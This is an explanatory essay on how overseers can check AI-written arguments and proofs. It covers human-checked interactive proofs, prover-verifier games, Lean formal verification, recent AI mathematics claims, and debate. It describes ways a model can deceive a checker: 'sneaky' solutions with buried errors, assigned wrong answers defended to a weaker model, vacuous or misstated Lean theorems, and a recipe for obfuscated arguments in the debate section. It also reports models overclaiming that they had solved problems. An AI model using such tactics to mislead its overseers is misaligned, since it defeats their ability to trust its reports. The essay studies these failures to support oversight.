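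Mathematicians can sometimes make a small error easier to catch by spreading its effect over many values. Suppose two offices each hold what should be the same list of 100 numbers. If the lists differ in one entry, comparing one random entry finds the difference one time in 100. Each office could instead use its list as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculate the polynomial's value at the same random point, and the offices could compare the two values. If they work with remainders after division by a prime just over a million, two different lists can give the same value at no more than 99 of the million or so points, so one comparison misses a difference less than once in 10,000 attempts.

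Probabilistically checkable proofs take this much further. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) defines them as proofs that a randomized program can check by reading a limited number of bits. A theorem from the 1990s shows that a prover can rewrite any formal proof this way. A program can then read a small, fixed number of bits, however long the proof is, and reject a false claim at least half the time. But the rewriting requires exact statements and rules to start with, and nobody knows how to do it for a page of prose about reagents.

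### When a person does the checking

The verifier in an interactive proof is a program that never makes a slip. Zhang and colleagues put a person in its place and let both sides make mistakes. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The model states a claim, which stays fixed, and gives an initial argument for it.
2. The person asks for a particular detail, and the model supplies it.
3. The person checks the detail, and rejects the claim if the check fails.
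4. If the check passes, the person increases an evidence score, M, which starts at 1. The person accepts the claim once M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false-acceptance rate they will tolerate.
5. If the person runs out of rounds first, they reject the claim.

The person may also ask for clarification, but the answers don't add to the score.

The size of each increase depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

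q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and each pass multiplies M by 1/q̄. For Freivalds' check, q is 1/2, so M doubles with every pass if the person never slips. If δ is 5 percent, M has to reach 20, which takes five passes.

The first theorem is a soundness guarantee. If the claim is false, then for every strategy the model might use, including one that adapts to the person's questions,

Pr(the person accepts) ≤ δ

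The proof resembles an argument about fair bets. When the claim is false, each check multiplies M by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so the average value of M never rises above 1. M can therefore reach 20 in at most 5 percent of reviews of false claims, because a higher rate would push the average above 1.

The second theorem is a completeness guarantee. Suppose that the claim is true and that K passes are enough to reach the threshold. Let aₘ be the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer in round m, and let cₘ be the value of c in that round. Then

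Pr(the person accepts) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

The guaranteed acceptance rate for a true claim shrinks with every round, so even rare human slips can lower it substantially. If a review needs 20 checks, the model always answers adequately, and the person carries out each check correctly 98 percent of the time, the guaranteed rate is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. The actual rate may be higher, since some slips do no harm, but it will be 67 percent if every slip makes a check fail.

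Zhang and colleagues give an example in which someone with a fixed budget of effort checks a product of two 20-by-20 matrices. The checker wants to accept at most 5 percent of wrong products and at least 90 percent of right ones. Five rounds of Freivalds' check meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3 percent of wrong products and at least 91.1 percent of right ones. With four rounds, the limit on wrong products accepted is above 5 percent, and with six, the guaranteed acceptance rate for right products is below 90 percent.

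Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the person would do it correctly only 93.8 percent of the time, so up to 6.2 percent of wrong products could pass. But when they halve the assumed difficulty of full multiplication, it also meets both targets.

The schedule doesn't fit the protocol nearly as well. If the organizer draws requirements at random and carries out 90 percent of the checks correctly, limiting the chance of accepting a false claim to 5 percent requires 332 passed checks in a row. If the organizer draws at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up on whatever looks suspicious, it requires 1,663. The follow-up questions may well find a real conflict, but they don't strengthen the guarantee, because the model's answers could steer the organizer away from one. Checking all 100 requirements once would be more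 sensible.

To use these theorems, an overseer has to find q and c for the task, and finding c may take more than an ordinary experiment. A study might show that people carry out a check correctly 98 percent of the time on average, but c has to hold even when a model words accurate answers in a way that makes mistakes likely. For many questions, q is also unknown. If the overseer from the exam example asks why the base removes a particular proton, nobody knows how often a false derivation would pass that check.

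Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations without people, in which one language model defended an answer and a second one questioned it. These simulations did not use the prescribed checks or the evidence score. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged, for the pairs with enough data. GPQA Diamond is the set of science questions described earlier, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set.

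| Questions | Model that answered | Model that questioned | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

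Discrimination was around 50 points for both pairs on GPQA Diamond, far better than for any group of readers in the exam experiment. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood.

In another test on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6.1 percent of these answers, or 9.1 percent when Sonnet was also told it was facing a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 14.9 percent for Sonnet's ordinary mistakes, although that figure comes from only 47 answers. Ordinary mistakes presumably cluster on the hardest questions, where Haiku is also likely to be wrong, while the assigned wrong answers covered every question. The acceptance rate for deliberate deception may therefore not be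 an upper limit on the rate for honest mistakes.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to train both the prover and the verifier, as Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, which sets up a game between two neural networks. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and it rewards the prover whenever the verifier says yes, even if the correct answer is no. The verifier can therefore benefit from the prover's messages only if it can check them.

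Anil and colleagues proved that the prover's best strategy depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits first. A prover that commits first does best to send messages that contain no information, because the verifier can exploit any pattern in them. If the verifier settles on its rule first, the prover gains by sending a valid proof whenever one exists. An overseer should likewise decide what counts as a pass before reading the argument.

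In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the color of a small plus sign in a picture but could look at only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when its color was the one the prover was arguing for. Otherwise, the prover sent the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject such patches.

To test the result, Anil and colleagues stopped training the verifier and kept improving the prover's messages. The verifier still rejected almost all false claims, while one trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every one.

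In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models solving grade-school math problems. They call a prover checkable if its solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and if the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model family. The rejection condition is narrower than soundness in an interactive proof, which covers all provers. Because neural networks can't meet even this standard perfectly, the researchers looked for a low false-acceptance rate under a limited set of attacks.

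Training ran in rounds. In each round, a small verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger prover then practiced two roles, earning rewards in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier trained on a mixture that included these new solutions.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. One early solution that scored well with the verifier discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and whether the seller's relatives had put pressure on him. A later one answered a problem about two roommates who need to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to four gallons and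 $100 each.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a prover only to get correct answers made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately as the training went on. People's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written math and solved fewer problems.

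The method made the prover less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only to be correct.

The main human test used the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes, so it provides little evidence about deception. In an earlier pilot, Kirchner and colleagues showed people sneaky solutions, and people judged them less accurately in later rounds. But the pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers consider it potentially flawed because practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

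Kim and Lee suggest that one model shouldn't have to be both correct and easy to check. They first train a solver only to get correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution in a checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. They call a translator that does this faithful, even if the rewritten solution doesn't describe how the solver worked. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers so that a verifier can learn to reject them.

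The solver got 57.0 percent of 1,024 grade-school problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 percent. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3 percent right. They acknowledge that this prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They also used small, old models. The translator had to write up all of the solver's answers, including the 43 percent that were wrong. Kim and Lee did not test the translated solutions on people, so they have not shown that people can catch the errors.

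### Learned verifiers and fixed ones

A trained verifier has no guarantee like the one for Freivalds' check. Anil and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues both proved that the verifier would be sound if training reached a certain kind of equilibrium, but nobody can guarantee that it does for large neural networks. The evidence for a trained verifier is that particular attacks failed. Kirchner and colleagues found that after the first round, none of their attacks fooled a verifier one-hundredth the size of the prover within 8,000 training steps. A longer or different attack might have succeeded, and they say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover.

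Many failed attempts to fool a verifier don't guarantee that it will reject every false argument. If a verifier rejects all 300 false arguments in a test, its false-acceptance rate for arguments from the same source could still plausibly be 1 percent. The test sets no limit on the rate for arguments from a different source. Learned verifiers also need to be trained on problems with known answers, and it is uncertain how well they would work on questions without known answers.

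Amit and colleagues (2024) proposed self-proving models, which are trained to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that this method relies on a hand-written verifier.

For example, a model might output 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21 as support. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

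The verifier is sound against every prover and never changes, so training the model can't weaken this check. Training can only increase the share of questions for which the model finds a proof. That share is an average, so the model may fail on the question an overseer cares about, but the overseer then knows that the proof is missing. The main limitation is that somebody has to write a sound verifier for each type of question. A proof assistant can serve as a single verifier for any claim that people can state in a formal language, but nobody has stated the exam question about reagents in such a language.

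## Computer-checked proofs and ordinary written proofs

The most widely used proof assistant is Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura began developing it in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains why mathematicians want it. Mathematicians can't check every result they need, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. If a result comes with a formal proof, they can build on it wherever it appeared, even if the author was a language model.

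### How Lean checks a proof

Lean needs a formal statement and a proof object. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" holds, then "Q and P" holds. The letter h stands for a proof of "P and Q". The second line is the proof object, which pairs the proof of Q from h with the proof of P from h, in that order.

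A small program called the kernel works out what each part of the object proves and compares the result with the statement. If the author had written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, the object would prove "P and Q" instead, and the kernel would reject it.

People seldom write long proof objects by hand. They write commands, such as "simplify this expression" or "start a proof by induction", and Lean runs them to build the object. A language model can write the commands too, and it may fail thousands of times before it succeeds. The kernel checks only the finished object, so the author's identity, honesty and earlier failures don't affect the result. A failed check doesn't show that the theorem is false, because the proof may just have a gap.

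If the proof passes Lean's check, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author can add others, and an added axiom could be the theorem being proved. Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will only give a warning. A careful reader therefore asks Lean to list everything the theorem depends on.

Proof-checking software can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a very short bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Readers can protect themselves by running several independently written checkers, because a false proof would have to pass all of them.

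### When the formal statement differs from the intended one

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose a textbook asks for x² + y², given that x + y = 2 and xy = 3. The answer is −2, because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy = 4 − 6. The squares of real numbers can't add up to a negative number, so the textbook must mean complex numbers. But suppose a model answers 7 and states its claim like this, where ℝ stands for the real numbers:

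```
theorem answer (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : x + y = 2) (h₂ : x * y = 3) :
    x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 7
```

This theorem has a valid proof:

1. The assumptions imply that x² + y² = −2.
2. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so x² + y² is at least 0.
3. These two results contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, including x² + y² = 7.

The theorem is true only because no real numbers satisfy its assumptions, so the same proof would work with 8 or a million in place of 7. An overseer can guard against such theorems by asking for values that satisfy all the assumptions, or for a formal proof that such values exist, neither of which exists here.

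Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. When Lean divides one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) by another, the result must also be a natural number, so Lean rounds down. Suppose the largest safe dose of a drug is 3 grams, and a model outputs the claim that a patient can safely take 7 grams in two equal doses. In Lean, the claim might be `7 / 2 ≤ 3`. Lean treats whole numbers as natural numbers by default, so 7 / 2 is 3 and the statement is easy to prove, even though each dose is really 3.5 grams. Writing `(7 : ℝ) / 2 ≤ 3` makes Lean use real numbers, and the statement is then false and has no proof.

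Both people and models make mistakes when they translate problems. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu and colleagues found that a model perfectly translated 25.3 percent of a set of competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found discrepancies between the informal and formal versions of more than half the problems in a widely used competition set.

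The same study tested models on the whole task of reading a problem, translating it and proving the result. Earlier work had reported success rates of up to 97 percent for translation and 69 percent for proof, which would give about 67 percent for the whole task if failures were independent. When a proof counted only if it matched the original problem, the best success rate was about 36 percent, rising to 70 percent after the researchers corrected the problem set. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are not current, but they show that scoring translation and proof separately can miss mismatches between the two.

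Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that perfect translation is impossible to automate in general. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text can be harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. But this result covers every possible text and doesn't establish how often a translator will misread an ordinary theorem.

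### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An overseer runs less risk if somebody other than the prover writes the formal statement, preferably before the proof exists. This happened with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of the primes. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code.

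Nobody could have read that much code in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof. They had confirmed four things:

1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
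3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, some of them in other programming languages.

The checkers ran on an exported file that contained only the raw proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

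The first of the four checks needed human judgment. Experts had to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are tiny compared with 17 million lines, and a longer proof would not have made this harder. The statement is that the function equals zero only at certain known points and at points whose first coordinate is one half. It also has to exclude the point 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value.

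unwire.hk reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The prize therefore depends partly on people's agreement, which the checkers can't supply.

### Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose

Models more often write proofs in words and formulas, as mathematicians do, and a person or another model has to judge them. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 percent of the points, and every other model earned less than 5 percent. The models usually claimed to have solved the problems anyway, so these claims were almost useless for judging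 whether a solution was correct.

This result is out of date. A few months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. One way to produce such improvements is to train models to find faults in proofs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025):

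1. One model, the verifier, learns from proofs that experts have scored. It lists the faults in a proof and gives the proof a score.
2. Another model checks whether those faults are real, so that the verifier can't earn rewards by inventing them.
3. The prover trains to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. It also assesses its own proofs and earns rewards for doing so accurately.
4. As the prover improves, the verifier examines its new proofs many times over, and the results become training data for a better verifier.

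With a lot of computing time per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. But its verifier, like other trained verifiers, is not guaranteed to be sound.

Research problems are harder to grade than competition problems. First Proof, an exercise held in February 2026, consisted of ten problems that leading mathematicians had solved in their own work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple had been open for years. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI concluded after feedback from experts that at least five of the model's proofs were likely correct. It had also been confident in another proof that turned out to be wrong, and experts were still assessing several more. These figures come from OpenAI, and its researchers sometimes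 asked the model to clarify or refine its arguments.

Google DeepMind reported that its system, Aletheia, solved six of the ten problems, according to a majority of the experts who assessed its proofs. The experts disagreed about one of the six. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, but specialists who read a written proof may disagree about whether a gap is a minor omission or a fatal error.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

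On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics manuscripts have formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that results without formal proofs may contain errors.

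Some errors were found almost immediately. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

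Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised are about 2.4 percent of the total. This isn't an error rate, because some of the revisions may have been minor and nobody had reviewed the whole collection. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

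If a result has a formal proof of the right statement, it doesn't matter how many other attempts failed. For results without one, how the company selects them could matter a good deal. A wrong proof of a famous conjecture looks more significant than a correct proof of a minor one, so choosing significant results may also favor mistaken ones, unless the company removes those first.

Readers can't use the quality of the writing to decide which results to trust. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. When she asked ChatGPT about the release, it dismissed at least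 one prominent result as a serious hallucination. None of these reactions shows that a theorem is false, and a badly written manuscript with a valid formal proof is more reliable than an elegant one without a formal proof.

Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. OpenAI had released ten other results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model formalized each argument in Lean. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

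### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) claims a solution to another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI says its proof shows that it can. The company released a 166-page paper with a formal proof in Lean.

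Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean proof and found that the formal proof is not a translation of the paper. The paper uses four extra derivatives of a function to control a related quantity, while the Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker than the paper's claim. An estimate concerning the fluid's pressure also differs, as does the method of proving it. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help describe the discrepancies and examined the mathematics themselves. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

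They attribute such mismatches to how models produce formal proofs. A model uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. This process doesn't require the code to follow the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding another one.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code had compiled might have concluded that Lean had confirmed the faulty proof.

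Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, provided the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's four-derivative estimate still has to check that part of the paper.

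Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. In their version, a fluid that starts out calm reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released. Until they release it, nobody else can check the whole argument.

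OpenAI handled a third prize problem differently. In October it announced a proof of the problem's first half, that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists confirmed that the formal statement matched the problem, which required human judgment, and relied on Lean to check the rest. The committee published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members said they did not claim to fully understand.

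### Proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians object that such proofs don't explain why a result is true, which is what they most wanted to know. Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and James Maynard of Oxford told the New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true." He and others had a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," although he believes it could help the field after serious rewriting.

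In Aristotle's terms, a proof of this kind isn't a demonstration, because it doesn't help anyone understand the cause. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

One reply is that knowing whether a claim is true is valuable in itself. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them even if no one can explain the proof. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who defended Alpöge, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things" and that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

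That work may be easier with a formal proof at hand. According to a talk published by Lean (2026), Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had small lingering doubts about one of his own theorems. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze said that Lean had helped them find their way through "the thick jungle that this proof is." But a formal proof doesn't always add insight. Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

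Understanding a proof also helps people notice when the formal statement is wrong, a practical benefit that this reply leaves out. Anyone who follows the proof that x² + y² = 7 will notice that it never uses the number 7 and will check the assumptions to find out why. The same mistake would be much harder to notice in a million-line proof that nobody had read. Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, but when a model writes both the statement and the proof, the overseer may need to find someone who can read at least the statement.

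## Long arguments in which nobody can find the error

An overseer who can't judge a page of reasoning as a whole may be able to judge it one step at a time. Suppose a derivation has fifty steps, each step is 99 percent likely to be right, and mistakes occur independently. The probability that all fifty are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, so the overseer could reasonably approve every step and still have weak grounds for the conclusion. To be 95 percent sure of the whole derivation, the overseer would have to be about 99.9 percent sure of each step.

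The result also depends on how the mistakes are related. Suppose an author builds a fifty-step argument in which exactly one step is false, and the overseer has no idea which. Each step is 98 percent likely to be right, but the probability that all fifty are right is zero.

### Judges who each see one step

In factored evaluation, each step of an argument goes to a different judge, who sees nothing else. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) tried this with 49 arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations from the review, and another expert added quotations to undermine it.

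Some judges saw the claim with its subclaims, and others saw one subclaim with its quotations. They estimated how likely the claim or subclaim was to be true. The arguments had about four steps on average, at least four judges assessed each step, and an argument passed only if every step did. The judges disagreed so widely that the verdicts depended on how the researchers combined the estimates. The table gives the acceptance rates that the published results imply under three rules for combining them.

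| Rule for passing a step | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically every judge gives at least 23% | 42% | 4% | 38 points |
| About three-quarters of judges give at least 50% | 50% | 36% | 14 points |
| Half of the judges give at least 75% | 25% | 16% | 9 points |

The researchers picked the 23 percent rule after seeing the results, so its low false-acceptance rate may be partly luck. Judges also leaned towards believing the claims. Their average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, even when the expert considered the claim false.

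Nine false claims passed under the 50 percent rule, and in eight of them the judges overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and so could not point out the missing evidence.

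Splitting an argument can also remove context that a judge needs. A judge who reads only a review's description of some activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" may believe they are in high school. The rest of the review suggested they were adults, but no short quotation made this clear. These arguments were short, and nobody had tried to make their errors hard to find.

### Obfuscated arguments

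In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. They hoped each model would expose the errors in the other's argument, so that the judge would have to examine only the disputed point. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people took the roles of the debaters and the judge.

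The debaters argued about physics problems. In each round they made claims and objected to each other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The first judges, recruited online, were often careless, so the researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement was meant to keep the debates about something the judges couldn't work out alone.

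Barnes and Christiano closed several loopholes as they found them. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by having a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement explain what it meant. But they had no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

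Their problems included one about a ball on a string. In a hypothetical version, a ball slides on a frictionless table while its string winds around a fixed post. An expert knows the ball's speed stays the same because the string always pulls at a right angle to the ball's motion. A dishonest debater claims the ball speeds up, and supports this by dividing the motion into 64 short stretches and giving figures for the forces and speeds in each. The expert knows at least one figure is wrong, because together they give the ball energy from nowhere. But the expert would have to redo the calculations to find the error, and the dishonest debater may not know where it is either.

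The expert's reason is short only for someone who already understands forces and energy. For a judge who doesn't, the expert has to justify each of those ideas, which makes the honest argument long too. Barnes and Christiano give two honest arguments that each had around 30 claims with less than half of the detail filled in. At the lowest level reached, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was nearly certain or 96 percent likely. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest argument must contain an error somewhere, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

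A cleaner example is RSA-2048, a very large number that isn't prime, as a test like Miller–Rabin shows, but whose factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which claim to dispute, round after round, could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They worry because the physics arguments had no such distinctive form.

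They also give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and claim both of these:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will find it correct 1,023 times out of 1,024.

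Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. There is still little evidence of how common the problem is. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the answer was "Not systematically".

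### Writing out every step

The original theory of debate didn't have this problem, because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped that assumption. Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. One model writes out its whole computation, including its prediction of what a person would say wherever the task calls for human judgement.
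2. The other model points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting a person at most once. If the step is right, the first model wins, and otherwise the second one does.

In the earlier conference schedule example, a second model could go through all 100 requirements and point out Lee's double booking, and the organizer would have to check only that conflict.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. They also proved that the honest model needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against a far more powerful opponent. They extended this to human judgements that vary at random, and checked the main theorem of that extension in Lean.

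A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), uses the same idea to count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. The smallest sufficient number is called the debate query complexity. For a computation made of s simple logical operations, it is at most log₂ s + 3. With about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the second model disputes and three more for that operation's two inputs and its output. The result again assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not address obfuscation. Bits also don't measure a person's effort, since judging a claim whose answer is a single bit may take an hour.

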